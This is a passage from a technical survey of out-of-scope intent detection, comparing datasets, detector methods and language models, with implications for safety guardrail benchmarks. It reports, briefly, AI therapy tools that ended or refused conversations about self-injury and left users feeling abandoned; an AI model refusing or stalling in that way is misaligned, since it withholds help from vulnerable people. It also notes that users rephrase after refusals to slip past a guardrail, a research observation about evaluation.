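Most intent datasets have no out-of-scope queries. In BANKING77, a widely used dataset, all 13,083 customer queries belong to one of 77 banking intents. Researchers get around this by removing some intents from the training data and adding them back for the test, where a detector should label their queries "unknown". Lin and Xu (2019) followed earlier work in using this method in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*. They kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and averaged the results of 10 runs. Researchers still use these proportions, as *Beyond the Known* (2024) did to test large language models.

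The protocol takes little work because the queries already have labels. Researchers can also repeat a test with different intents hidden to see whether the result depends on which ones they chose.

The scores are hard to interpret. Papers usually report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, the F1 of Lin and Xu's detector fell from 69.6 with 25% of intents known to 39.6 with 75% known. On SNIPS, a set of voice commands from varied domains, it barely changed, from 79.2 to 78.8. Lin and Xu think the ATIS score fell because its intents are so alike that hidden ones overlap with known ones.

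That is plausible, but F1 also falls when unknown queries become rarer. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unknown queries and wrongly flags 10% of known ones. Its F1 is 0.87 if 75% of the test queries are unknown, but 0.76 if only 25% are. The effect is stronger on ATIS, where about 71% of test queries belong to one intent, "flight". Lin and Xu were more likely to keep large intents as known, so unknown queries must often have been rare.

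CLINC150 has the same problem when researchers use it this way. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) hid some of CLINC150's intents and added all 1,200 out-of-scope queries to the test set. By my count of their test data, unknown queries make up about 80% of the test set when 25% of intents are known and 41% when 75% are known.

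 Scores from the two settings are therefore not comparable.

Hidden intents also leave out a large part of what people send. Each is a coherent group of similar requests that someone thought of while designing the dataset, and none resembles the background radio speech in the smartwatch logs. A safety team could use the same protocol by hiding "fraud" from a classifier that covers violence and weapons. This would test whether the classifier catches a harm that somebody had already named and illustrated, but not whether it catches harms that nobody had thought of.

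### Near out-of-scope queries

Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries have little to do with any given domain. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked 100 of them in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) and found four related to banking and none to credit cards. A banking assistant tested on these queries rarely faces a banking request that it doesn't support.

They built harder sets by hiding some intents from the classifier during training. They hid five of the 15 intents in each of CLINC150's banking and credit card domains, choosing ones that resembled the remaining ten. For example, they hid questions about when a bill is due but kept questions about how much it is. For BANKING77, they hid 27 intents and kept 50. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 10 training examples per intent and a threshold on the top probability. The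 far queries are CLINC150's original out-of-scope queries.

| Supported intents | Out-of-scope queries | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | Far | 89.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| CLINC150 banking | Near | 76.6% | 86.4% | 72.7% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | Far | 87.5% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | Near | 81.0% | 83.9% | 75.8% |
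| BANKING77 | Far | 70.3% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| BANKING77 | Near | 59.7% | 79.1% | 55.8% |

Recall is far higher here than in the original CLINC150 tests, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds that weighted recall and in-scope accuracy equally. They also chose separate thresholds for near and far queries, which a deployed system could not do. Even so, recall was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on near queries than on far ones.

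The effect on supported requests was larger. Judging from the figures for the banking domain, RoBERTa rejected about 9% of supported requests when the out-of-scope queries were far and about 23% when they were near. Precision fell partly because the test had only 350 near queries, compared with 1,000 far ones.

Shared words explain only some of the confusion. Zhang and colleagues masked the words that confusing pairs of intents had most in common, and RoBERTa still got most of the pairs wrong. It assigned one query about a water bill to the wrong intent with a confidence of 0.84, even with the word "bill" masked.

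Far queries can also be harder to catch than near ones. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, trained an extra class mostly on near out-of-scope examples. It caught 93% of near queries but only 33% of far ones. Their own method, which lowers the classifier's confidence when a query is far from the training examples, caught 81% of near queries and 71% of far ones. The extra class had learned to recognize the kind of out-of-scope query it was trained on. A catch-all harm category could fail in the same way if its examples all resemble one another.

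A detector can rank queries well on these sets and still perform badly because of how its threshold was chosen. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, tested a Mahalanobis detector on the banking set with near and far queries combined. Its AUROC was 96.6, but F1 on supported intents was only 14.3 when they chose the threshold on the same validation data they had used to tune the classifier. F1 rose to 83.2, with the same AUROC, when they set aside some of that data for the threshold alone. The classifier had partly fitted the validation queries it was tuned on, so they looked more familiar than new queries would, and the threshold chosen on them was too strict.

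### Messages from live chatbots

Test sets built from paid workers' messages or hidden intents can only approximate real traffic. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) used the first messages that real users sent over 15 days to three live chatbots, run for a mattress shop, a fitness supplement shop and an online gaming company. About 60% of the test messages (1,413 of 2,371) were out of scope. Many were close to the supported topics, such as "Covid19 how can you deliver", which all four commercial platforms in the test misclassified as a request to check a delivery postcode.

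The best overall accuracy on each set was in the low 70s. On the gaming chatbot's set, a program that rejected every message would have scored 72%, because that share of the messages was out of scope. In-scope accuracy was also low, at best 73.5%, 84.0% and 66.5% on the three sets, even with a threshold so lenient that it rejected few messages. On CLINC150, the comparable figure was more than 90%. When Arora and colleagues removed training examples that meant nearly the same as others, BERT's accuracy on the mattress set fell from 73.5% to 57.1%, which suggests that the model relied on wording more than meaning.

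Qian and colleagues later ran four methods on a version of HINT3 with some intents hidden. Out-of-scope recall was 38% to 55%, compared with 65% to 79% averaged over all the study's datasets.

HINT3's annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the labels, mainly because the boundaries between intents were unclear, and domain experts settled the rest. Arora and colleagues also labelled messages in mixed languages or non-Latin scripts as out of scope, even if the chatbot supported the request, so a detector could get credit for rejecting a customer because of the language they used.

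Few companies publish their customers' conversations. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (2026) describes a chatbot for manufacturing procurement, but its experiments use BANKING77 as a stand-in because the company could not share such conversations for privacy, legal and contractual reasons.

### Whether the user can try again

Larson and colleagues reported recall but not precision because they expected users to try again after a needless fallback. *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how often users do, based on 17,136 exchanges between 1,685 people and a Taiwanese banking chatbot. In 1,607 of those exchanges, the conversation made no progress even though the user wanted something within the bank's service. In about half of these, the chatbot said it didn't understand and asked the user to rephrase. In the rest, it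 picked the wrong intent.

Users reworded or repeated their request in only 35% of cases. In the other 65% they changed the subject or left, and in 18% they stayed away for more than 10 days. Of those long absences, 45% followed a single failure.

For most messages, users reacted similarly to a needless fallback and a wrong answer. But when they were explaining or finishing an earlier message, more than half left for good after a fallback, roughly twice the rate after a wrong answer, although there were only a few dozen such cases. Li and colleagues suggest that users gave up easily because they could go to the bank's website or a branch instead. These results are evidence against treating the fallback as the milder error, at least for a chatbot that only gives general information. A wrong match could do much more damage with a chatbot that can transfer money.

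Trying again makes less sense when a rejected input is sent to a weaker model. The user gets an answer instead of a request to rephrase. Unless the service announces the switch, they may not know there is anything to retry and might accept a worse answer.

It makes even less sense for someone in a crisis. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, an interview study with adolescents, one participant described AI therapy tools that would not continue a conversation about self-injury, and added that "sometimes I need to talk about it". *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, reports that models have sometimes ended high-risk conversations without explanation, leaving users feeling abandoned. Neither source measures how often this happens, but both describe harm caused by how the system responded to a message. Recall and precision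 don't measure that harm, because the classifier may have been right that the message was about self-injury.

A fallback response that invites users to try again helps a bank customer who asks for a balance in an unusual way, but it also helps someone looking for a phrasing that the guardrail will miss.

### What a guardrail benchmark would need

A guardrail benchmark could borrow several features of these sets. It should include near and far messages and report results on them separately, since a detector can do well on one kind and badly on the other. It should keep each writer's messages together, as CLINC150 does, and reserve some data for choosing the threshold. Some messages should come from real traffic, with a record of how often annotators disagreed.

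It would also need labels for harm, which none of these sets has. Each message needs one label for the harm category it fits, if any, and another for whether it is harmful, so that researchers can find harmful messages that fit no category. Annotators may find the second label harder to assign than an intent. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, found no consensus standard for identifying a crisis, so two careful people could label the same message differently.

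A test set also needs enough harmless messages to measure a low false positive rate. At the rate of about 0.1% needed in the earlier example, CLINC150's 4,500 supported test queries would produce four or five false alarms. The count could easily be two or eight by chance, so a set of this size is too small to show whether a guardrail meets the target.

All of these sets test one message at a time, and HINT3 deliberately includes only the first message of each conversation. But in the Taiwanese bank's records, messages that referred back to earlier ones caused some of the failures most likely to make users leave.

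Finally, the people who wrote these messages had no reason to disguise what they wanted. Crowd workers were following a prompt, and customers of a mattress shop wanted the chatbot to understand them. Someone trying to get past a guardrail will change the wording after each refusal, so a guardrail benchmark needs testers who can respond to the system's replies.

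## Experiments comparing out-of-scope detection methods

Researchers have compared dozens of detectors on CLINC150, BANKING77 and similar datasets. The detectors differ mainly in what they base a rejection on: the classifier's confidence, distances between embeddings, a boundary around each intent, or training on examples of messages to reject.

### Confidence scores

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline. When Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on labelled queries from CLINC150, this score separated supported queries from out-of-scope ones with an AUROC of 97.1.

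The energy score uses the classifier's raw scores without turning them into shares of a total. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, write it as

S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

where a low value suggests that the message is out of scope. If the three banking intents get raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, S is 2.3. If they get −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9, S is −7.7. Softmax gives both messages a top probability of 0.73, so only the energy score can tell them apart.

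In practice, energy scores improve little on softmax scores. With five training examples per intent, Talur and colleagues got an AUROC of 95.0 for energy and 94.1 for softmax on CLINC150, but 88.9 for energy and 89.3 for softmax on the voice commands in SNIPS. A likely reason is that the usual training loss depends only on differences between the raw scores. Adding 10 to all of them leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly lower their overall level for unfamiliar messages.

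Both scores need a model that has learned the classes. Liu and colleagues tested them on LLaMA, a family of large language models, with film reviews as the familiar data. They calculated the scores from the model's predictions for the first token of each class name. Without fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model's energy score had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.96.

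### Distances in embedding space

The Mahalanobis detector scores a message by its distance from the nearest intent:

d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here h is the message's embedding and μ_c is the average embedding of the training examples for intent c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely examples spread around their intent's average in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the examples vary little. A deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in a direction with a variance of 4, but 100 in a direction with a variance of 0.01.

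Podolskiy and colleagues raised the AUROC on CLINC150 from 97.1 to 98.4 by using this distance instead of the top probability with the same fine-tuned RoBERTa. When each method caught 95% of out-of-scope queries, this distance wrongly flagged 6.8% of supported queries, compared with 11.6% for the top probability. Straight-line distance did much worse.

They attribute the Mahalanobis distance's advantage to fine-tuning, which had compressed the embeddings of supported queries into roughly as many directions as there were intents. Out-of-scope queries also varied in the remaining directions, where the inverse of Σ magnifies small deviations. The advantage depends on the encoder, the part of the system that produces the embeddings. With an older convolutional network on SNIPS, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 87.1, below the top probability's 93.7.

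It also depends on having enough data to estimate Σ. ROSTD, another set of requests to an assistant, has 12 intents, so five examples of each make 60 points. In a 768-dimensional space, 60 points can vary in at most 59 directions, so Σ has zero variance in every other direction and no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudoinverse, ignores those other directions, although they may be where out-of-scope messages stand out.

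Talur and colleagues confirmed that Σ was the problem. They kept the model trained on 60 examples but estimated Σ from about 30,000, and the AUROC on ROSTD rose from 85.0 to 98.9. A new chatbot doesn't have that many examples, so they proposed a correction called shrinkage, which adds a little variance in every direction:

Σ_new = (1 − α)Σ + αvI,

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is 0.1. The table gives their AUROCs with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 runs.

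| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 92.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Energy | 93.9 | 88.9 | 95.0 |
| Mahalanobis, standard | 85.1 | 76.6 | 94.3 |
| Mahalanobis, with shrinkage | 94.4 | 90.2 | 94.8 |

The standard version does well on CLINC150 because the dataset's 150 intents still provide 750 examples in this setting. Most of the other gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

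Adding intents also makes detection harder because out-of-scope queries end up closer to a known intent. On CLINC150, going from 3 intents to 20 reduced the distance from an out-of-scope query to the nearest intent centre by 20%. A long harm taxonomy might have the same effect on a distance-based guardrail.

Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of a cluster. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, use the score

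S(x) = −‖z − z_k‖,

where z is the message's embedding scaled to length 1 and z_k is the k-th closest training example. A message far from its neighbours gets a low score. Neither this nor the Mahalanobis distance was better throughout their tests of fine-tuned models. With very little data, cosine distance, which compares only the directions of embeddings, may be the best choice. When Liu and colleagues had one example per class, the Mahalanobis distance was no better than guessing, while cosine distance had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all four of their tasks.

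### How fine-tuning changes the distances

Podolskiy and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on the supported intents consistently improves detection, but two years later Uppaal and colleagues found cases where it worsens it. Their familiar data was 20NewsGroups, which contains posts from 20 online discussion groups, and their unfamiliar data included RTE, a set of short texts for testing logical inference. They set the threshold to accept 95% of newsgroup posts. RoBERTa accepted none of the RTE texts without fine-tuning and 24.8% of them with it, even using the best of three training methods.

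A pretrained model places the newsgroup posts in one cluster and RTE texts in another. Fine-tuning trains it to separate the 20 discussion topics, which splits the newsgroup cluster and leaves gaps between the pieces. RTE texts end up in those gaps, closer to the newsgroup posts than before. Longer training made this worse, and with one method the AUROC fell from 95.5 after one pass through the training data to 91.9 after ten.

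The result reverses for near out-of-scope inputs. Uppaal and colleagues also split a set of news articles by topic and hid some topics from training. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar articles, the nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted 84.5% of articles on hidden topics before fine-tuning and 46.5% after it. Before fine-tuning, all the articles sit in one cluster, so the model has to learn to separate topics before distance can help identify the hidden ones.

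This probably explains why Podolskiy and colleagues found the opposite. CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are written in the same style as its supported ones, so they resemble the hidden news topics more than RTE.

Later experiments also found a difference between near and far inputs, but suggest that the damage from fine-tuning is avoidable. Liu and colleagues found that LLaMA models of every size they tested had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on far inputs without fine-tuning. When they hid half of CLINC150's banking intents to test near inputs, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.95 for the 65-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score to 0.96. Its AUROC on far inputs was still 0.99, because Liu and colleagues trained it to write the class name as text. Attaching a separate classifier, as Uppaal and colleagues did, gave worse detection.

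The type of training data may also matter. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) reports that two ways of adapting a model to its domain improved detection. However, Ganguly and colleagues describe a paradox in which fine-tuning a model for a task, though necessary, degrades the geometry that detection depends on. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the encoder unchanged and measuring each input's distance from a single centre for all the familiar data.

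An unchanged model can't replace the classifier, though. Before fine-tuning, Uppaal and colleagues' RoBERTa identified the right newsgroup only 5% of the time, no better than guessing. A guardrail would need to handle both far and near inputs. A developer can run an unchanged encoder for the far ones alongside a fine-tuned encoder for the near ones, but this takes more computation.

### A boundary for each intent

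A single threshold treats all intents alike, although people phrase some requests in many more ways than others. DOC, a method by Shu, Xu and Liu, gives each intent its own threshold. It replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each intent,

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i)),

and rejects a message if every probability is below the threshold for its intent. The raw scores of −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9 now give probabilities below 0.0004, so the customer gets the fallback.

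Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, draw a ball around each intent instead. The centre c_k is the average embedding of the intent's training examples, and the radius Δ_k is learned. The detector rejects a message if it lies outside every ball:

‖z − c_k‖ > Δ_k for every intent k.

Otherwise, it assigns the message to the nearest centre.

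Suppose "report lost card" has a radius of 0.6, because customers phrase it in similar ways, and "transfer money" has a radius of 1.1. A customer asks for a card for their teenage son, and the message is 0.8 from the first centre and 1.3 from the second. The message is outside both balls, so the detector rejects it. A single cutoff of 1.0 would accept it as "report lost card", and the bank might block a card that nobody has lost. The single cutoff would also wrongly reject an oddly worded transfer request that is 1.05 from the "transfer money" centre, which the radius of 1.1 would accept.

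To learn the radius, Zhang and colleagues use a loss that pushes the boundary outwards for each training example outside it and inwards for each example inside it. Their formula simplifies to the average gap between an example's distance and the radius of its intent:

L = (1/N) Σ_i | ‖z_i − c_{y_i}‖ − Δ_{y_i} |,

where y_i is the intent of example i. The median distance minimises this loss. If five examples lie 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.4 from their centre, the best radius is 0.6.

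A radius at the median would leave about half of an intent's examples outside. A detector that rejected half of all supported queries could not score above about 67 F1 on supported intents. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores between 77 and 89 on CLINC150, so their boundaries must have been looser for the test queries than the loss alone implies.

The balls beat the older methods by a wide margin on some datasets. With a quarter of the intents known, their F1 on unknown queries was 91.8 on CLINC150, compared with 82.0 for DOC and 75.8 for OpenMax. On StackOverflow, a set of technical question titles in 20 classes, the balls scored 90.9, compared with 41.3 for DOC and 36.4 for OpenMax. On BANKING77 with three quarters of the intents known, they scored only 66.5, though that was still the best result. DA-ADB, a follow-up method from *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries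 for Open Intent Detection* (2022), usually does slightly better.

### Training on outliers

The methods so far learn only from supported requests. Another approach adds a class for everything else, as Larson and colleagues did with real out-of-scope queries. Zhan and colleagues avoid the cost of collecting such queries by making artificial ones. They pick two training messages from different intents, with embeddings h_α and h_β, and mix them:

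h_new = θh_β + (1 − θ)h_α,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The result is a point between two intents, and the classifier learns to label it "unknown". They also add ordinary sentences from public collections of questions and reviews. A trained classifier needs no threshold, because "unknown" competes with the intents like any other class.

On CLINC150, the mixtures contributed far more than the ordinary sentences. The table gives F1 on unknown queries.

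| Outliers in training | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 36.9 | 28.8 | 48.3 |
| Mixtures | 87.8 | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| Both | 92.4 | 90.3 | 86.3 |

The weak result for ordinary sentences fits what Larson and colleagues found with Wikipedia text. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point whether the sentences came from banking queries, technical questions or reviews.

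Accuracy on BANKING77 dropped sharply when Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 mixtures for every 100 real examples. They suspect that some mixtures fell inside a supported intent and taught the classifier to reject valid requests. Mixing would need particular care with a harm taxonomy, because a point between "violence" and "weapons" probably represents something harmful, and a guardrail trained to label it "unknown" might let it through.

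### DROID and a 2026 successor

DROID, by Rashwan and colleagues, combines outlier training with a threshold. It turns each message into embeddings with two encoders, a general-purpose sentence encoder and one trained to reconstruct damaged sentences from the chat system's domain. A small network learns to sort the combined embeddings into the known intents and "unknown", while the encoders stay unchanged. Its training data includes the same two kinds of outliers that Zhan and colleagues used. DROID also rejects any message whose top probability is below 0.7.

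The small network has about 1.56 million trainable parameters, compared with 125 million in Zhan and colleagues' model, so training it takes little compute. However, both encoders must still process every message, which takes up most of the running time.

Rashwan and colleagues report gains of 8 to 20% in out-of-scope F1. DROID beats the best older method in their comparison by 6 points on CLINC150, 8 on StackOverflow and 15 on BANKING77, averaged over the three proportions of known intents.

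Part of the lead may come from the test sets. Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to all three. Nearly all their scores for the older methods match the published ones to the second decimal place, which suggests that they did not rerun those methods on the enlarged sets.

Adding the CLINC150 queries to the test set could raise F1 substantially without any change to the detector. With 75% of intents known, about 760 of BANKING77's 3,080 test queries belong to hidden intents. A detector that catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the supported queries has an F1 of 0.70. If it also catches 95% of the 1,200 CLINC150 queries, most of which have nothing to do with banking, its F1 rises to 0.87. In this setting, Rashwan and colleagues report 91.2 for DROID and 69.4 for DA-ADB.

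It is also unclear what data DROID was given before the test. Rashwan and colleagues write that they held the hidden intents out and set the threshold on supported queries alone. But their validation data includes 221 unrelated sentences as examples of unknown input, and their data summary lists the hidden intents' queries under training. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) write in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, an earlier paper on the same system, that "unselected intents" served as out-of-scope examples during training and validation. If these were the intents in the test, DROID had been trained and validated on the kinds of query that were supposed to be unfamiliar to it. Zhan and colleagues state that their model was given none of the test outliers beforehand.

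The results depend heavily on the second encoder, which Zawbaa and colleagues adapted on unlabelled CLINC150 text. Rashwan and colleagues replaced it with an unadapted version on BANKING77, with a quarter of the intents known and 100 outliers of each kind. F1 fell from 94.2 to 86.6 on unknown queries and from 89.2 to 67.0 on supported intents.

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, return to boundaries. They use an unchanged encoder with only 22 million parameters and divide each intent into two clusters, since people may ask for the same thing in quite different ways. Each cluster gets the radius

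r = m + λs,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its examples' distances from the centre. The detector divides a message's distance from each centre by that cluster's radius, and rejects the message if every result is above 1. A separate pair of models then classifies the messages that it accepts.

This method had a higher out-of-scope F1 than seven older ones in all nine settings, by 0.85 to 17.12 points. But its F1 on supported intents was often lower. On CLINC150 with 75% of intents known, it was 66.3, compared with 89.0 for Zhang and colleagues' ball-shaped boundaries. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models that classify the accepted messages. The narrow radius may also contribute. With λ set to 0.5 on CLINC150, about 31% of a cluster's own examples lie outside the radius if the distances follow a normal distribution.

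Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with DROID. DROID's published out-of-scope F1 is higher in all nine settings, but its test sets contain the extra queries, so the better method cannot be determined from these figures.

### Thresholds, tuning data and changes of dataset

Many of the gaps between methods depend as much on the threshold as on the score. Zhang and colleagues gave the softmax baseline a fixed threshold of 0.5, and it had an F1 of 50.9 on unknown queries when a quarter of CLINC150's intents were known. Podolskiy and colleagues measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and the softmax score reached 97.1, only 1.3 points below the Mahalanobis distance. Their encoder and test set were different, but a poor threshold probably explains much of the baseline's low F1. A fair comparison would choose every method's threshold in the same way, on the same data.

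Researchers also disagree about whether that data may include out-of-scope messages. Zhang and colleagues used none, so they left OpenMax at its default settings, while Xu and colleagues used some to help choose λ. Having such examples is an advantage, but a developer whose chatbot has not launched yet will not have them. For a guardrail, the equivalent would be examples of harms that nobody has foreseen.

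Two papers can report very different results for the same method on the same dataset. The table gives F1 on unknown queries when a quarter of the intents are known. All three papers used BERT as the encoder.

| Method and dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Rashwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, CLINC150 | 50.9 | 73.2 | 59.3 |
| DOC, BANKING77 | 61.4 | 31.4 | 76.6 |
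| DOC, StackOverflow | 41.3 | 66.1 | 62.5 |
| Lin and Xu's detector, BANKING77 | 70.4 | 55.3 | 77.0 |

DOC's score on BANKING77 varies by 45 points between papers, which is three times DROID's average lead on that dataset. The researchers may have left different intents out of training, trained for different lengths of time or set thresholds differently. An improvement over a baseline therefore means little unless the researchers ran both methods under the same conditions.

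Rankings also change with the dataset. The next table gives Rashwan and colleagues' figures for some older methods, averaged over the three proportions of known intents. Local outlier factor flags a message if its neighbourhood is much emptier than those of the messages around it. KNNCL trains the encoder to pull together neighbouring messages with the same intent, then also looks for messages in sparse regions.

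| Method | CLINC150 | BANKING77 | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNNCL | 87.8 | 66.0 | 10.3 |
| Local outlier factor | 87.5 | 64.6 | 5.9 |
| DOC | 87.4 | 70.9 | 66.3 |
| Zhan and colleagues' outlier training | 84.7 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' balls | 88.6 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| DA-ADB | 89.8 | 79.3 | 85.4 |

The first three methods perform almost equally on CLINC150, but KNNCL and local outlier factor miss nearly all out-of-scope inputs on StackOverflow. A developer who tested only on CLINC150 would not have seen this failure.

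Of the older methods, only the two that learn a ball around each intent average above 75 on all three datasets. They are a sensible starting point for a new system, although all three datasets are in English.

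## Experiments with detectors that read a description of the scope

Nearly all the detectors compared so far learn what a chat system supports from example messages. A bank that adds a "dispute a payment" intent has to collect examples of it and retrain its classifier. A large language model can read the list of intents in its prompt, so the bank only has to add a line of text.

Rodrigues and Vas compared a trained classifier with a model that reads a list of intents by dividing CLINC150's 150 intents between two imaginary apps. A RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the first app's intents was 96.8% accurate on that app. It scored 0% on the second because it could only output labels from its training. Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each app's list but saw no examples, scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

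### A list of intents and "none of these"

Language models are better at choosing the right intent from a list than at recognising that none of them fits. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues gave ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) the names of the supported intents and told it to answer with one of them or "unknown". They compared it with UniNL, a nearest-neighbour detector fine-tuned on the supported intents. With half of BANKING77's intents hidden, ChatGPT recognised 22% of unknown queries and UniNL recognised 78%. For example, when a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled, ChatGPT chose an intent about charges for topping up by bank transfer.

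Longer lists made this worse. The table shows out-of-scope recall, in per cent, with 20 hidden intents and a growing number of supported ones.

| Supported intents | ChatGPT, names only | ChatGPT, five examples per intent | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 48.5 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 30 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 78.1 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

With 40 intents, the examples raised ChatGPT's accuracy on supported queries from 67% to 87% but hardly changed its out-of-scope recall. Similarly, with 20 intents, GPT-4 was much better than ChatGPT at choosing the right intent (87.5% against 74.8%), but its out-of-scope recall was only slightly higher (49.5% against 48.5%).

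When the list contained all 150 CLINC150 intents, ChatGPT made up a label for 8.5% of test messages. For example, it labelled a question about prime numbers "math", which fits the question but was not on the list. Wang and colleagues counted these answers as failures, although a developer could treat any unlisted label as a sign that the message is out of scope.

In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) merged narrow shopping intents, such as finding laptops by price and finding them by warranty, into broader ones. As the intents became broader or more numerous, the language models got worse at detecting out-of-scope queries, and their scores fell much more than those of SetFit, a small fine-tuned sentence encoder. This is a bad sign for harm taxonomies, whose categories tend to be as broad as "violence".

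Arora and colleagues also tested seven language models on HINT3's chatbot messages and three sets of shopping queries. The prompts included a description of each intent, the training examples most similar to the input, and instructions to reason before answering. Average out-of-scope recall ranged from only 25% to 64%. SetFit reached 49% after training on extra "out-of-scope" messages, which the researchers made by deleting or scrambling keywords in supported ones, so "looking for a gaming laptop" might become "looking for a".

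### What newer models changed

Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150. The RoBERTa model that Rodrigues and Vas fine-tuned detected only 58.1%, even though it had trained on out-of-scope examples. But the models' F1 scores, 85.0 and 73.0, imply that Claude also wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported queries (3.5%), compared with about 11 (0.2%) for RoBERTa. For a guardrail that looks for rare harms, the difference in wrongly rejected queries could matter more than the difference in recall.

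*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested ordinary language models and decision models on CLINC150, with an "out of scope" option added to the dataset's 150 intents. Decision models are a newer type of model that reads a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Qwen3.6-27B chose the "out of scope" option for 88% of out-of-scope queries, Gemma-4-31B for 71.5% and the commercial decision model Jev for 58.5%. Several smaller models chose it for less than 17%.

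Small encoders still perform very well when trained on labelled examples. Rafe and Das also ranked queries by each model's top probability, without the extra option. A fine-tuned DeBERTa with under half a billion parameters separated supported from out-of-scope queries with an AUROC of 0.989. Gemma's stated probabilities reached 0.925 and Jev's 0.921.

A model can also be excellent at matching requests but very poor at rejecting those that are out of scope. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models on synthetic customer requests with 4 to 21 options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models.

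| Model | Type | Requests that match an intent | Requests that match none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision | 83.3 | 86.8 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Language | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Language | 86.4 | 81.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Language | 87.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 90.5 | 29.2 |
| OpenJev | Decision | 92.2 | 27.1 |
| Jev | Decision | 92.1 | 21.5 |

OpenJev and Jev had the highest scores of all 22 models on requests that matched an intent, partly because they rarely returned "no intent". A developer who tested only such requests would pick one of them.

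Jev's recall also varies too much between tests for one figure to describe the model well. It caught 21.5% of unsupported requests here and 58.5% in Rafe and Das's test. In *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026), a search step first narrowed CLINC150's intents to the few most similar to the query. Jev then caught 84% of out-of-scope queries when it had two intents to choose from and 75% when it had ten. List length can't explain all of the variation, since the lowest figure comes from fairly short lists. The contact-centre requests may have been closer to the supported intents, or the wording of the options may have mattered.

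### Passing on only the uncertain messages

Reading the scope takes time. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median delay of 981 milliseconds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa. One call in 20 to Claude took more than 1.8 seconds. Decision models are quicker. Jev's median delay was 138 milliseconds in Rafe and Das's tests, on questions with at most five options. Small open language models often have poor accuracy, which limits their use as a compromise. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 of them, with up to 9 billion parameters, and found an average accuracy of 46.8% on CLINC150's intents.

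A hybrid system runs a small classifier on every message and calls a larger language model only when the classifier is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, Arora and colleagues ran their classifier, SetFit, up to 20 times on the same message, randomly switching off a tenth of the units in some layers each time. If the runs disagreed about the intent, they sent the message to the language model.

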